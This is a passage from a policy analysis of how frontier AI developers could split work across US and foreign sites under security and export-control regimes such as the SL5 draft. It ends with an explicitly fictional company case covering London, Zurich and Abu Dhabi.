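The personnel rules are harder to apply abroad. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the government's clearance questionnaire, and the company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From level 3, employees must report foreign contacts. From level 4, they must also announce their travel, and the company interviews them and their references. Level 5 is for the custodians of the weights, who also accept restrictions on their next job. Two people, including at least one custodian, must approve any operation on the weights.

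The draft lists equivalent screening standards for non-US citizens and for staff in international offices among its open questions. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether private vetting is enough at this level, even in the United States, and whether a company's certification of its own rooms provides much assurance. Both problems would be worse in London, where the developer would need help from British agencies that have no duty to give it.

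Another difficulty, which applies at every site, is that only level 5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Researchers must be in a Red Zone to use the network, so the rule, read literally, would require each of them to pass the strictest vetting or work under constant escort. That would undo much of the benefit of having five levels.

### Three ways to divide a developer

With a US-only core, the developer keeps unreleased weights, training code and dangerous tests in the United States, and gives its foreign teams lower-risk tasks, such as building products, studying models already on sale or doing research for publication. Publishable research is the easiest to place abroad, because BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* confirms that fundamental research needs no license. The developer still sends released models and research questions to the foreign teams, and they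 send back finished code. American officials can inspect the core without asking another government, but would normally have to rely on the company's own audits of the offices abroad.

The weak point of this arrangement is deciding in advance which work is sensitive. A London team that cleans data for a released model might discover a way to train the next one at half the cost, and the secret would already be outside the United States before anyone noticed. Staff in California will also be tempted to discuss a restricted problem with a colleague in Zurich if she is the only person who could solve it. The best foreign researchers may leave for companies that give them more interesting work.

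In an allied enclave, sensitive work stays abroad in a secured building that both governments supervise. Weights, code and results move in both directions, but only on approved drives and links. British officials would have the right to inspect the building, and American officials would inspect it under an agreement between the governments. The supervisors could document what each person may see by copying a Pentagon practice for foreign staff. A checklist reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026) limits foreign staff to the access they need for their work and requires the site to keep a letter recording that access for review.

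Britain has suitable vetting, but it is not meant for protecting unreleased commercial weights, which are not classified. Only the Security Check and Developed Vetting count for access to other governments' classified information, according to the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021). Another British scheme certifies how well a company looks after its vetted staff. A company without a cleared site can join only if it must supply vetted people for government contracts (UK government, 2021), so a purely commercial laboratory would not qualify unless Britain widened the scheme.

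A supervised site can also satisfy its rules without giving much assurance. In 2010 Huawei opened a center in Banbury where vetted British staff examined its telecommunications equipment. A board led by British intelligence officials later oversaw the center. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the center's staff could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Inspectors of an AI enclave could check the weights against a digital fingerprint, but code that researchers rewrite every day would cause a similar problem.

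The allied enclave is also the arrangement most vulnerable to political disputes. If the two governments had a serious disagreement, one would control the building that held the weights, and the other could forbid people to use it.

A separate foreign company would have its own board, staff and computer systems, and the American developer would keep little more than shares. This reverses the arrangement under which BAE Systems, a British company, runs its American business. Only what the contract allows, such as released models and licensed software, would pass between the two companies. The host government could inspect the foreign company under its own laws, while American officials would depend on license conditions or audit rights in the contract. The separation would be incomplete, because US technology generally stays under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) after export (Code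 of Federal Regulations, 2019).

Amazon has tried something similar for cloud computing. Its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, has German operating companies and staff who live in the EU, though Amazon still owns it. Amazon gives some of the staff access to a copy of the source code so that they can keep the cloud running if they lose contact with the United States. An independent AI laboratory would need the same kind of copy, but training code is among the things a security regime would most want to keep in the United States.

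The separation could fail in two ways. If the parent kept deciding what to research, the separate board would be independent in name only. If the parent gave up that control, it would have paid to create a competitor or, more likely, a company that could not afford a frontier training run.

### What separation costs in research speed

The evidence on speed is mostly qualitative or borrowed from other fields. Mitch and colleagues compare the burden their four models place on industry but do not quantify the delay.

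Under the SL5 draft, researchers inside an enclave could not write and run code interactively. They would have to submit each program for testing and a digital signature first. Assuming this takes a day, someone who now tries eight small changes in an afternoon would have to prepare them as a batch and wait until the next day for the results. The ban on cameras and microphones also rules out video calls from a Red Zone, so staff in London and California would have to discuss protected work in writing or in person. Thiergart and colleagues warn that training one model across distant sites may become infeasible. They would allow faster experiments outside the enclaves, so the delays would mainly affect people who need the weights themselves.

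In 2003 James Herbsleb and Audris Mockus reported that software changes at the telecommunications company Lucent took about two and a half times as long when people at more than one site worked on them, apparently because such changes involved more people. Their study measured the effect of distance but not of secrecy. Communication tools have improved since then, but security rules would take some of them away.

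If a fifth of a laboratory's tasks crossed a security boundary and each of those took 2.5 times as long, as the Lucent ratio implies, the average task would take 30 percent longer (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3). If only a twentieth did, the increase would be 7.5 percent. These are rough illustrations, since nobody has shown that the Lucent ratio holds for AI research, but they suggest that a developer should give each site whole projects instead of splitting every project between sites.

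### A developer in London, Zurich and Abu Dhabi

Marlowe, a fictional Delaware company based in San Francisco, has a 300-person research subsidiary in London, a 40-person office in Zurich and a rented training cluster in Abu Dhabi. It has no classified contracts and has received no letter from BIS.

The table gives the law in force in December 2026 and then an invented regime, in which three new rules apply:

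- BIS puts unreleased weights and training code on its control list and treats use of an unreleased model as an export.
- Unreleased weights may leave the United States only for enclaves that an allied government certifies against the SL5 draft. Britain has an agreement to do this, but Switzerland and the UAE do not.
- Vetted staff in Britain and Switzerland may use training code and unreleased models in a Red Zone under a license exception.

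The AI Diffusion Rule is a precedent for treating Switzerland less favorably than Britain, because it left Switzerland out of the top tier. "Conditions" means allowed with conditions.

| Work | Site | Current law | Assumed new regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased weights | London | Allowed: no EAR entry | Conditions: certified enclave |
| Unreleased weights | Zurich | Allowed: no EAR entry | Barred: no certification agreement |
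| Unreleased weights | Abu Dhabi | Conditions: EAR chip rules; no entry for weights | Barred: no certification agreement |
| Training code | London | Allowed: no EAR entry | Conditions: license exception |
| Training code | Zurich | Allowed: no EAR entry | Conditions: license exception |
| Training code | Abu Dhabi | Allowed: no EAR entry | Barred: new EAR entry, no exception |
| Use of unreleased models | London | Allowed: EAR, for ordinary answers | Conditions: license exception |
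| Use of unreleased models | Zurich | Allowed: EAR, for ordinary answers | Conditions: license exception |
| Use of unreleased models | Abu Dhabi | Allowed: EAR, for ordinary answers | Barred: new EAR rule, no exception |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | London | Conditions: EAR and ITAR, by content of output | Conditions: the same, inside the enclave |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Zurich | Conditions: EAR and ITAR, by content of output | Barred: tests need an enclave |
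| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Abu Dhabi | Conditions: EAR and ITAR, by content of output | Barred: tests need an enclave |
| Customer service with released models | London | Allowed: no EAR entry | Allowed: outside the new rules |
| Customer service with released models | Zurich | Allowed: no EAR entry | Allowed: outside the new rules |
| Customer service with released models | Abu Dhabi | Conditions: EAR chip rules, including section 744.24 | Conditions: the same chip rules |

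If Marlowe adapted a model using classified data, the NISPOM would bar the company from storing that version at any of the three sites, either now or under the new regime. The table also leaves out the federal framework for testing models before release, because the White House has said it will keep the framework secret, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

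Under current law, Marlowe may place almost anything almost anywhere, so most of its protection depends on its own plan. It finds that 230 people in London need only released models and ordinary code, 55 use unreleased models, and 15 can move weights or disable safeguards. It vets the three groups at the three depths that Khawam and Schnabel suggest.

Under the EAR, a Brazilian researcher with permanent residence in Britain counts as British, but a Chinese colleague on a British work visa counts as Chinese. BIS illustrates the permanent residence rule with the example of an Indian citizen. Marlowe lets the Chinese researcher use the unreleased model but keeps her out of tests designed to draw out weapons information. Before doing so, it asks British lawyers whether it can defend that decision under discrimination law.

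Marlowe trains its next model in Abu Dhabi because it has no spare capacity in Texas. It uses its own administrators and keeps the encryption keys in California, but people with access to the building could still attack the chips. Better hardware might one day protect against such attacks. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among the most important priorities in AI security.

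Then Congress passes the new rules, and Marlowe has to stop training in Abu Dhabi, move the unfinished model to the United States and delete every copy left behind. It keeps the cluster to serve released models. BIS could attach security terms to future chip deliveries, since the EAR, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, already require end users in certain countries to sign a safeguard plan for high-performance computers. If Abu Dhabi supplied a fifth of Marlowe's training capacity, and training time depended only on computing power, the next model would take about 25 percent longer to train until the company found replacement chips.

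In Zurich, six people work with training code or unreleased models. The new rules would let them continue in a Red Zone, but Marlowe decides a shielded room for six is not worth the money. American inspectors would also need Swiss permission to visit, because Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code makes it a crime to perform official acts for a foreign state in Switzerland without authorization. Two of the six move to London, and the others switch to released models.

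An enclave in London is worth the expense because a US-only core would take 72 people off their current work, including the two from Zurich, and a separate company would have no cluster of its own. Marlowe therefore builds the enclave and gives it complete projects, mainly dangerous-capability evaluations and research into how models work internally. New weights arrive by courier. The 57 people below the top level of vetting need escorts, so if one escort can watch ten people, six must be on duty at all times. Marlowe also has to start building early, because the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the rooms already exist.

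BIS could still send Marlowe a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, and the London staff would lose access to the model that evening. Neither the new license exception nor anything Marlowe builds would protect it from such an order. Before it signs the building contract, Marlowe needs the US-British agreement to guarantee that certified enclaves can keep operating while the two governments discuss any new restriction.
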